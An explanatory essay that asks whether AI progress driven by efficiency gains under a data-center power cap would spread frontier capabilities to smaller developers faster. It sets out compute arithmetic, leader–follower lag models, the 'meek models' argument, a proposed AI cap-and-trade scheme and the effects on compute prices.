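# Whether efficiency-led AI progress under a power cap speeds the spread of capabilities

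## What a power cap, efficiency gains and proliferation mean

The computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models use a great deal of electricity, and their owners want more of it every year. If the supply stops growing, developers can still make progress, but more of it has to come from efficiency: better training methods, ways to run a finished model with less computation, or chips that do more work with the same energy. Some expect capabilities to reach small companies, universities and individuals sooner, since these improvements do not require a giant data center. Others expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they apply the same improvements to far more hardware.

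Proliferation here means the spread of a capability to more actors, including some who would misuse it or whom nobody can supervise. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models at any given time. Other developers, called followers, reach the same level later, and this delay is called the lag.

A power cap is a limit on the electricity available to AI data centers that keeps their capacity below what developers would otherwise build. The limit can be physical (the grid has no spare connection), economic (power costs more than it is worth) or legal (a regulator refuses the permit). No such cap is holding the whole industry's capacity flat in 2026. *AI energy use*, a tracker from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A strict cap is therefore an extreme case, useful for working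 out what would follow if one existed.

### From watts to effective compute

Compute is the number of computing operations that go into training or running a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Four quantities determine how much of it a training run gets from its electricity:

physical compute = power × operations per joule × utilization × time

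A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying power by time gives energy, and multiplying energy by operations per joule gives computation. Utilization is the fraction of their theoretical peak performance that chips reach in practice. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electricity research institute EPRI, puts it at 30–40% for training runs. Servers also need power for networking and cooling, which roughly doubles the draw of the chips inside them, and the building adds another 10–30%. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip rated at 700 watts, therefore needs about 1,500 watts in total.

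The same relation holds for growth rates. EPRI divides the annual growth in training compute (4-fold) by the growth in the length of training runs (1.26-fold) and in hardware energy efficiency (1.4-fold), and gets 2.27-fold annual growth in power demand. By Epoch AI's account, OpenAI tripled its data center power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about 4-fold a year because its hardware also improved.

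A measure of physical compute leaves out how efficiently the training method uses it. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a model gets from a given amount of training compute. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. The two are multiplied because hardware and algorithmic gains compound each other, an observation that goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain depends on the scale of training, so a single number for all developers is a simplification.

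Suppose a developer has 150 megawatts and cannot get more. That is enough to run 100,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt of chip power, or about 10¹⁵ per second for the whole chip. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in 100 days (8.6 million seconds). These numbers are realistic. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts, and EPRI estimates that the training run used roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

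Let operations per joule improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, and keep the run at 100 days:

| Year | Power | Physical compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 150 MW | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 150 MW | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 9 | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |

Effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or almost 18-fold over two years, on a flat supply of electricity. Most of the growth comes from algorithms. The rest comes from new chips, which the developer has to buy. If it kept its old H100s, it would get only the 3-fold annual gain from algorithms.

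A model's error falls slowly as effective compute rises, and part of it never goes away, so capability does not grow in proportion to compute. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, illustrates this with a curve on which ten times the compute removes only about 13.5% of the error that more compute could remove. Lu concludes that steady progress needs efficiency to keep doubling, because each step would otherwise take more energy than the last.

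### Kinds of efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency, as defined above, concerns training. Inference means running a finished model, and inference efficiency is the useful output the model gives per unit of compute, energy or money. It matters to everyone who uses a model, including people who could never train one.

Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The paper attributes a 23-fold reduction to changes in the models and 1.4-fold to busier machines. But the median covers whichever models were serving users at the time, so moving people to a smaller model counts as a gain even if the answers get worse. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure,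 the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and found that it falls 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithmic progress accounts for about 3-fold a year. The price of running frontier models meanwhile rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew and used more computation for reasoning.

Hardware efficiency can mean operations per joule, which matter to a developer short of power, or operations per dollar, which matter to one short of money. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar rose about 49% a year for chips bought between 2023 and 2025. The two have risen at roughly similar rates, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to.

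Performance per dollar can improve without any gain in performance per watt. Google pays procurement cost for its own TPU v6e chip, while buyers of an H100 also pay Nvidia's margin, which is partly why Epoch AI puts the TPU's performance per dollar at nearly six times the H100's. If Nvidia cut its margin, a university could afford more chips, but a company with no spare megawatts could not power any more. An Nvidia A100 from 2020 may be a bargain second-hand, but it does about a third as much computation per watt as the B200 of 2024, which makes it a poor use of scarce power. A small developer also gains little from saving electricity alone, because energy costs are small relative to hardware costs (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

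Even the choice between watts and joules can change the measured efficiency gain. For models that run on local machines, *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports that newer hardware gave a 1.7-fold gain in accuracy per watt and a 5.9-fold gain in accuracy per joule, because the newer chips also finish sooner. Accuracy per joule is the more useful measure under a power cap, since a chip that finishes sooner can start on the next request. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark around this idea. Its lead metric, Agents per Megawatt, is the number of AI agents that a system can run at once, at acceptable speed, per megawatt of measured power.

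### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of who benefits when training gets more efficient. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns the dollars into a compute budget, b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the budget into performance, p = f_a(b). Together:

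p = f_a(f_h(i))

This relationship can be drawn as a rising curve, with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. When either function improves, the curve shifts left and up. The leftward shift means that the same performance costs less, so more actors can reach it, which is called the access effect. The upward shift means that the same investment buys more performance, which is called the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

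Both effects come from the same shift in a single curve, so both sides of the dispute can cite the same improvement. Pilz and colleagues consider three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches the threshold for some capability X first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well past the threshold, so a capability can spread while the large investor keeps a lasting lead. This result assumes that each actor's investment stays constant, that all get the same efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions.

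Money is the only input in this model, and a power cap adds another. A capped developer's compute budget is the smaller of what its money can buy and what its electricity can run:

b = min(f_h(i), power × operations per joule × utilization × time)

Cheaper chips do not improve performance for a frontier developer limited by electricity, but they still lower the cost of entry for a follower with power to spare. More operations per joule help the capped developer but do little for the follower. Better algorithms help both. A cap that binds only at the frontier could therefore shift the benefit of cheaper chips toward followers, but the shift is slight as long as operations per dollar and operations per joule improve at similar rates.

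### A larger share and a faster rate

A power cap raises the share of progress that comes from efficiency, but this does not mean that efficiency improves faster. Suppose the developer with 150 megawatts had instead increased its power 2.27-fold a year, as in EPRI's example. Its effective compute would have grown 9.5-fold a year rather than 4.2-fold, and efficiency would have supplied 64% of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Under the cap, efficiency supplies all of the growth. Chips and algorithms improve at the same rate in both cases, and total progress is slower with the cap.

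How soon a follower reaches a given capability depends on the rate of efficiency gains. A follower with a hundredth of the frontier developer's compute, a constant power supply and full access to the same efficiency gains would take about 6.4 years to reach 91 times the frontier developer's starting effective compute, with or without the cap. The frontier developer would reach that level in two years without the cap and 3.1 years with it, so the cap would shorten the lag from 4.4 years to 3.2. The lag shrinks only because the frontier developer gets there later, and nobody outside the frontier has the capability any sooner. A shorter lag on its own is therefore poor evidence that a cap has sped up proliferation.

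The follower arrives earlier only if efficiency improves faster. This could happen if developers short of power moved researchers and money into efficiency work, or if AI systems took over the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the second possibility with chips and human staff held fixed. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes able to do more of the research tasks fast enough and each doubling of cumulative research input at least doubles research output per unit of compute. The paper's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of output per doubling of input, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, which suggests that existing data cannot settle whether progress would keep accelerating.

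A cap could also slow algorithmic progress, because developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input that matters. In its model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving compute growth eventually halves efficiency growth. Under this model, if the cap in the example above cuts compute growth from 3.2-fold a year (2.27 × 1.4) to 1.4-fold, algorithmic progress eventually falls from 3-fold a year to about 1.4-fold. The follower would then get the capability later than without a cap.

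Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption contestable, and the drop is smaller if human researchers count as an input and their number keeps growing. At the other extreme, Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute their experiments would need. Much of the disagreement about how a cap affects the rate is about which of these inputs is scarce.

### Three routes of proliferation

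An actor can gain a capability by training a comparable model. This takes training compute, data and skilled people, and it gets cheaper as algorithms improve and a dollar buys more operations. The original form of the access effect covers only this route.

Downloading a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, is far cheaper than training a model. Another developer has already paid for the training, as Meta had when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. The user needs only a machine that can run the model, so access depends on inference efficiency and the price of that machine. The developer of such an open-weight model can no longer recall it or enforce rules of use, and users can modify it. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position as those users.

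Buying access requires only an ordinary computer. The customer sends requests to the developer's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API). Capabilities reach the most people this way, but the developer keeps the weights and can build in safeguards or refuse service. A power cap affects this route most directly, because every request uses the developer's limited electricity, whereas a downloaded model uses the user's.

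## The case that efficiency-led progress spreads capabilities faster

Frontier developers are hard to catch partly because their compute grows every year. A follower can improve its methods and still fall behind, since the leader improves its methods too and adds far more chips. A power cap stops the leader from adding those chips, while developers keep finding better methods, which spread from one to another. A follower that uses little electricity can also still add compute under the cap. On this view, the gap between them should close.

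### The premises

The argument depends on compute being what keeps leaders ahead, and there is good evidence for this. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, came from training compute, from progress shared across the field, and from techniques particular to its developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90%. The top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, enough by itself to explain the top score's rise from 30% to 85%. The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. Their compute figures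 for closed models are outside estimates, but the pattern holds without those models.

Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. A cap on the largest clusters would not directly stop this access effect.

The next premise is that efficiency methods are ideas, which are hard to keep secret. Every developer has to buy, install and power its own chips, but it can learn a training method from a conversation with another developer. RAND, a policy research organization, considers such insights harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents and the memories of its staff.

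Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how quickly outsiders can reconstruct a method. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some of them using several times less compute. Rivals who know that something works also know where to put their effort. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a repeating cycle in which a frontier developer jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer the advance. By their benchmarks, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and about five to six months to match the first strong agentic ones. However, part of this catching up comes from training on the leader's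 outputs rather than learning its methods.

Followers can also discover methods themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible for researchers limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments behind the transformer, the design nearly all language models use, ran on one machine with eight chips. But the catalogue covers only the published experiments that introduced each idea, and omits failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that an idea works at scale. The compute used in such experiments has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is more pessimistic, warning that energy limits could substantially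 slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms.

Some methods stay private for a while. Developer-specific techniques contributed about as much as shared progress to the 50-fold reduction that Mertens and colleagues measured. Leakage therefore gives the follower some of the leader's efficiency gains, probably late, and the argument is strongest when it assumes only this much.

The last premise is that followers below the cap can still add hardware. A follower with a hundredth of the 150-megawatt cluster described earlier has 1,000 H100s and draws 1.5 megawatts. It could triple its power use every year for three years and still draw only about 40 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a developer spending less than $30 million on compute can rent chips with almost no lead time, while the largest projects need new data centers that take years to build. This assumes that the cap doesn't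 restrict small users. A law that applies only above some size wouldn't, but a shortage on the grid might.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a legal cap of this kind, under which governments would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters into monitored data centers. Algorithmic progress would make the threshold less effective over time, because each year a smaller cluster could train the same model. Barnett cites estimates of this progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run would fit on a cluster a hundredth the size after a little over four years at the lowest rate, or about 14 months at the highest. If progress continued long enough, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no government could monitor every such card. Barnett's proposal therefore also restricts research into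 better algorithms.

### The meek-models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put the claim that the distance closes into mathematical form. They compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget never changes, and call the second developer's models "meek". Their measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Loss falls as a power law in effective compute, C, toward a floor:

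L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

The paper uses A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and a loss floor of L₀ = 1.7, which represents the part of human text that no model can predict. With this α, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

Suppose both developers start with the same effective compute, C₀. After t years the gap between their losses is:

gap = A × [(g_alg × g_h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_alg × g_h × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

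The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels out. The growth factors are annual:

- g_h = 1.4 is the growth in hardware efficiency, here operations per dollar. Both developers benefit from it.
- g_alg = 2.8 is the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which doubles effective compute about every eight months. Both benefit from this too.
- g_i = 3.57 is the growth in spending on compute, and only the leader has it. Gundlach and colleagues get it by dividing the historical growth in training compute (5-fold a year) by the growth in hardware efficiency (1.4).

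The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year on a constant budget, while the leader's grows 14-fold. With a starting budget of $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives these values:

| Years | Leader's annual budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
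| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

At first the leader pulls away, because extra compute still reduces loss a lot. Later the leader has little left to gain, while the meek model is still improving. By year ten the leader spends 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak.

Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

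t = ln[ln(g_alg × g_h × g_i) / ln(g_alg × g_h)] / (α × ln g_i)

With the values above, the leader's advantage peaks 3.3 years after the start. Gundlach and colleagues count from 2019, when GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000–50,000 to train, and place the leader's greatest advantage over a developer with that budget in the early to mid 2020s. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the peak comes about ten years after the start.

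A cap lowers g_i to 1 in the formula once the leader can no longer expand. Gundlach and colleagues tested something close to this. They slowed or stopped investment growth after five years, as energy limits might, and found little change in the gap. With the numbers in the table, stopping investment growth completely gives a gap of about 0.06 in year ten instead of 0.09. The cap helps the meek developer a little, but most of the convergence comes from diminishing returns and would happen without it. A cap imposed before the gap peaks would matter more, because the gap would start shrinking at once instead of continuing to widen.

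The argument so far concerns loss, and a small difference in loss can matter a great deal. By the paper's formula, an ideal observer would need to see about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the gap's peak, and still only 30 in year ten, to decide with 95% confidence which of two models predicts text better. A human reader would need far more. When the paper translates loss into benchmark scores, the gap also rises and then falls, but the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

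Gundlach and colleagues raise doubts about their own model, which assumes that developers are all learning to predict the same body of human text. Models trained by trial and error, or on data made by other models, may learn skills that the text does not contain, in which case they have no common limit to converge on. In a contest such as a game, a slightly better player can also keep winning. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, finds that convergence is guaranteed on measures with an upper limit, such as percentage scores, but not on many measures without one. It also finds that if leaders keep their methods private, the meek developer improves more slowly but still eventually converges on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress is shared. This may take a long time, and the gap can grow in the meantime.

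The data support the argument better for using models than for training them. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best commercial model overall with the best one priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens, and found that the gap in their MMLU-Pro scores had narrowed quickly. For training, they had only parameter counts, and the gap at a fixed model size looked constant or even growing. They call that evidence inconclusive.

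Their theory also predicts faster convergence for users. They assume that a fixed inference budget can run a model with nine times the effective size each year, and a model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute. The models a user can run therefore improve quickly until the budget covers the best one and the gap closes. This works only if the developer sells access to that model or releases its weights.

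### How long a follower has to wait

A shrinking gap in loss does not mean that the follower is fewer years behind. If the leader has R times the follower's compute and the ratio stays constant, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

wait = ln R / ln g

years, where g is the annual growth in the follower's effective compute. Take again a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute and the same efficiency gains. At the illustrative rates used earlier, g is 4.2 (1.4 × 3), and the wait is ln 100 / ln 4.2, or about 3.2 years.

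If the leader quadruples its power in the year before the cap, on top of the shared gains, its advantage becomes 400-fold, and the follower will reach the leader's new level about 4.2 years after the leader did. Quadrupling is on the high side. With the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for OpenAI's power, the wait would be about 4.0 years.

| Scenario | Calculation | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
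| Leader quadruples its power for a year | ln 400 / ln 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Leader capped from the start | ln 100 / ln 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Capped, and algorithmic gains double to 6-fold a year | ln 100 / ln 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Capped, and the follower triples its hardware each year | ln 100 / ln 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Capped, and algorithmic gains fall to 1.4-fold a year | ln 100 / ln 1.96 | 6.8 |

A power cap alone stops the follower's lag from widening, but shortening it takes faster efficiency gains or a follower that keeps adding hardware. Under the cap, the follower stays 3.2 years behind the leader, while the gap between their losses shrinks by about 20% a year because each year of progress brings a smaller improvement. The models available to small developers therefore get closer in quality to the leader's, but the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its spread stays the same.

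Growth in the follower's hardware is the more effective of the two ways to shorten the wait, because it also reduces the ratio. A follower that triples its hardware every year matches the capped leader after a little over four years, if it can find the money and electricity. Faster algorithmic progress is less certain to help, because a cap might slow algorithmic progress instead. If it fell to the 1.4-fold rate of the earlier example, as in the table's last row, the wait would more than double.

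An earlier forecast was close to the 3.2 years. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. It also projected that developers cut off from better chips would trail the frontier by two to three years if algorithmic improvements remained widely available.

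Real followers have caught up faster than the formula above predicts. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Yet Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and the formula gives a wait of about 1.6 years for a tenfold gap in training compute. The formula leaves out anything that helps only the follower, such as training on the leader's outputs, and benchmark scores may make followers look closer than they are. Either way, shared efficiency gains cannot explain a four-month lag, so a short lag is weak evidence that efficiency alone closes the gap.

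### A cap-and-trade system for AI

If a cap helps small developers only when something else speeds up efficiency or helps them grow, a policy could try to do both. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a policy in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, partly for this reason. They argue that the race to build larger systems has priced out academics and small companies, and that a market for efficiency would reduce emissions and provide income for efficient newcomers. They cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer working under chip export controls, as evidence that limited compute can lead to efficient methods.

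The system borrows from carbon markets. Each year a government body gives free allowances to every company that uses more than a set number of FLOP. An allowance entitles the company to use a certain amount of power for inference. Company i receives

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

where Oᵢ is the number of FLOP the company uses, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and Cᵢ is an adjustment that the regulator normally sets to 1. A company that needs less power than the benchmark has allowances left over, which it can sell or save for a later year. A company that needs more has to buy allowances, cut its use or pay a harsh penalty. As companies become more efficient, the regulator tightens the benchmark.

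Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use fewer FLOP under this system. In their model a company that uses x FLOP bears a loss in performance of x^(−k) and a cost of a × x, so it does best at

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

Trading adds a price b to every FLOP, because a company that uses one gives up the chance to sell the allowance for it. The best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

which is always smaller. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company goes from 10 units of FLOP to about 7.1, a cut of 29%.

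The proof models one company at a time, with no leader or follower, so it does not show that small developers catch up. Two companies with the same k and the same costs make the same proportional cut, however many allowances each receives, because the allowances affect only how many FLOP a company buys or sells. The proof also takes efficiency as given, so it cannot show that methods improve faster.

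The design also fits the argument for faster spread poorly in other ways. It covers inference but exempts training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting all AI development would harm leading research. A frontier developer could therefore keep expanding its training runs, which the cap was supposed to stop. Inference has no fixed limit either, because a company's allowances rise with the FLOP it uses unless the benchmark tightens fast enough to offset the increase.

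The income might not reach the intended companies. When Cᵢ is 1, a company that keeps its output constant has a surplus of

Oᵢ × (B − Eᵢ)

where Eᵢ is the power it actually needs per FLOP. Of two equally efficient companies, one that runs a hundred times as much inference has a hundred times as much to sell. Efficiency depends heavily on having new chips, which favors rich companies, and a startup running second-hand hardware could end up buying allowances from a frontier developer. Universities and very small companies would fall below the threshold for taking part, so they would have nothing to sell.

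A regulator could correct some of this by lowering Cᵢ for companies that behave monopolistically, which Bornstein and Bedi would allow. That would move money toward smaller participants, and if they spent it on chips, they would add hardware faster than the leader, as in the table's 1.8-year scenario. The market could also speed up research into cheaper inference, which would help anyone running an open-weight model if companies published the methods they found.

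## The case that the largest developers stay ahead

A method that lets a small developer get more out of its chips usually works for a large developer too. Suppose a new technique triples algorithmic efficiency, and both the 150-megawatt developer from the earlier example and a follower with a hundredth of its compute adopt it. The follower's 100-day training run goes from 3.5 × 10²⁴ to about 10²⁵ effective FLOP, and the leader's goes from 3.5 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁷. The follower's model gains abilities that the leader's models already had, and abilities that require 10²⁷ effective FLOP appear first in the leader's models.

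Pilz and colleagues expect this performance effect to matter most where a capability has a threshold. A language model trained on very little compute cannot write coherent sentences, but one trained on more can power a chatbot. The first investors to cross the next threshold face little competition until costs fall further. Smaller companies may have to specialize, as some did in 2023 with models that did worse than GPT-4 on general tests but better in niches such as finance. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz add that leaders may push the frontier forward faster than others can catch up.

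This part of the argument holds under a power cap. The leader can't add hardware, but it still has a hundred times as much as the follower.

### The leaders' other advantages

Pilz and colleagues list several further reasons why leaders might keep or extend their advantage, and a cap affects them very differently. It most weakens the advantage leaders get from growing investment. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Under a cap, spending more no longer buys a larger cluster unless the company outbids someone else for electricity. The company can still buy newer, more efficient chips for the same building. It would then sell its old chips, and a follower with spare electricity would be a likely buyer.

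Proprietary technology is a more durable advantage for the largest developers. Large companies can hire the best researchers and often discover new methods first. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and their internal teams probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers, although a lower price alone is little help to a company short of power.

Leaders could also use their own models as researchers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that if models become good enough to improve chips and algorithms, the largest developers will be able to run more of them, and more capable ones. They might not share those models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth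 expected public release. Some thought companies might sell weaker versions and keep the full ones. A power cap would strengthen the incentive to hold models back, because serving customers uses electricity that could instead run automated researchers. But companies need revenue, and the interviewees expected commercial pressure and leaks to work against secrecy.

An early lead can outlast the technical advantage that produced it. The company with the best model can build it into products people already use, grow large enough to cut its costs, or shut out smaller rivals. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects. Market data partly support the idea. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, and found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens at six times the price of open ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*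 (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%, so customers evidently value something that benchmarks don't measure. But the most popular model usually lost its position within a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. The advantage therefore seems to belong to frontier developers as a group more than to any one company. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the inference market, however, so this evidence is limited. A power cap could weaken the advantage, because a company without the electricity to serve new customers must raise its prices or turn them away.

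In zero-sum competition, only relative performance matters. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than other firms, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the opposing side's. A small lead in such fields can be almost as valuable as a large one, so the largest developers can keep their advantage there under a power cap, even if the gap in loss shrinks as Gundlach and colleagues predict.

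Pilz and colleagues allow one clear exception, which is when performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves it. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a device that responds to a fixed set of voice commands and does not get more useful by learning rare words. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, further efficiency gains mainly help the followers, with or without a power cap.

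It is hard to tell from test scores whether AI models are near a ceiling in capability. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models as more competitive than ever. It also warns that benchmarks are saturating, so the similar scores may reflect the limits of the tests rather than those of the models. Even if models did reach a ceiling, a large developer could run more copies of its model than smaller rivals could, or run them faster.

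### Cheaper AI and the price of compute

A follower that rents its chips competes with other customers for them, and efficiency gains can raise the rental price. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource makes it cheaper to use and raises demand so much that total consumption grows.

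Epoch AI, in an essay written a few weeks after R1, agreed that spending on compute would rise but rejected the analogy. Most studies find that energy efficiency now reduces energy use, while greater efficiency in using water has often increased consumption. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace other goods and services with AI when AI gets cheaper. In the standard economic model,

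spending on AI / spending on everything else = k × P^(1−σ)

where P is the relative price of AI and k is a constant. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for each task to a third, and the price of AI falls by the same proportion. If σ is 2, spending on AI triples (as long as AI is a small part of the economy). Compute itself costs the same as before, so demand for it triples too. If σ is 0.5, both fall by about 42%.

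Epoch AI expects σ to be above 1 because better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile and capable AI could replace human labor. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, compared with about 0.6% spent on computing hardware. Spending on AI compute has also risen more than 1,000-fold while algorithms were improving, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because investors may have had other reasons to spend. Spending on computers in general also grew as prices fell, reaching about 1% of GDP by 2000, but then shrank relative to the economy. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one. It accepts that the AI market would also saturate if progress stalled at today's chatbots.

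Short-run evidence suggests a smaller rebound. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity just above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut raises token use by slightly more than 1%. At exactly 1, an efficiency gain passed on to customers would leave total compute use unchanged. Their estimate relies on price differences between companies serving the same model, so some of the measured increase in use probably comes from customers switching suppliers. They doubt that the Jevons paradox operates across the market in the short run.

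Over longer periods, people may find more demanding uses. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents' usage rose from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price of a given quality fell. The paper could not establish that price caused the increase, and its estimates of the price effect were positive in some cases and negative in others. But customers sent more complex work to more capable models, which suggests that better performance may raise demand more than low prices do. That favors whoever has the best model.

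Under a power cap, higher demand cannot bring forth more supply, so compute gets more expensive. In the model above, if efficiency improves by a factor e and the supply of compute stays fixed, the price of compute rises by a factor of

e^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ at 2, a threefold efficiency gain raises the price of compute by 73%. A task that now needs a third of the compute therefore costs 42% less, compared with 67% less without the cap. The cap weakens the access effect but doesn't eliminate it, and the owners of chips with a power supply collect the difference. A follower that rents compute by the month pays the higher price, which a frontier developer with its own data centers avoids.

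Chip rentals in early 2026 suggest how this might look. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, shows the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For a follower renting 1,000 H100s for 100 days, that raises the cost from about $4.1 million to $5.6 million. The increase cancels roughly ten months of progress in computation per dollar, at the 49% annual rate Epoch AI reports. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for as few as 64 chips had none left. AI labs had meanwhile locked in large clusters for four or five years, and they renewed contracts on older chips that would otherwise have returned to the market.

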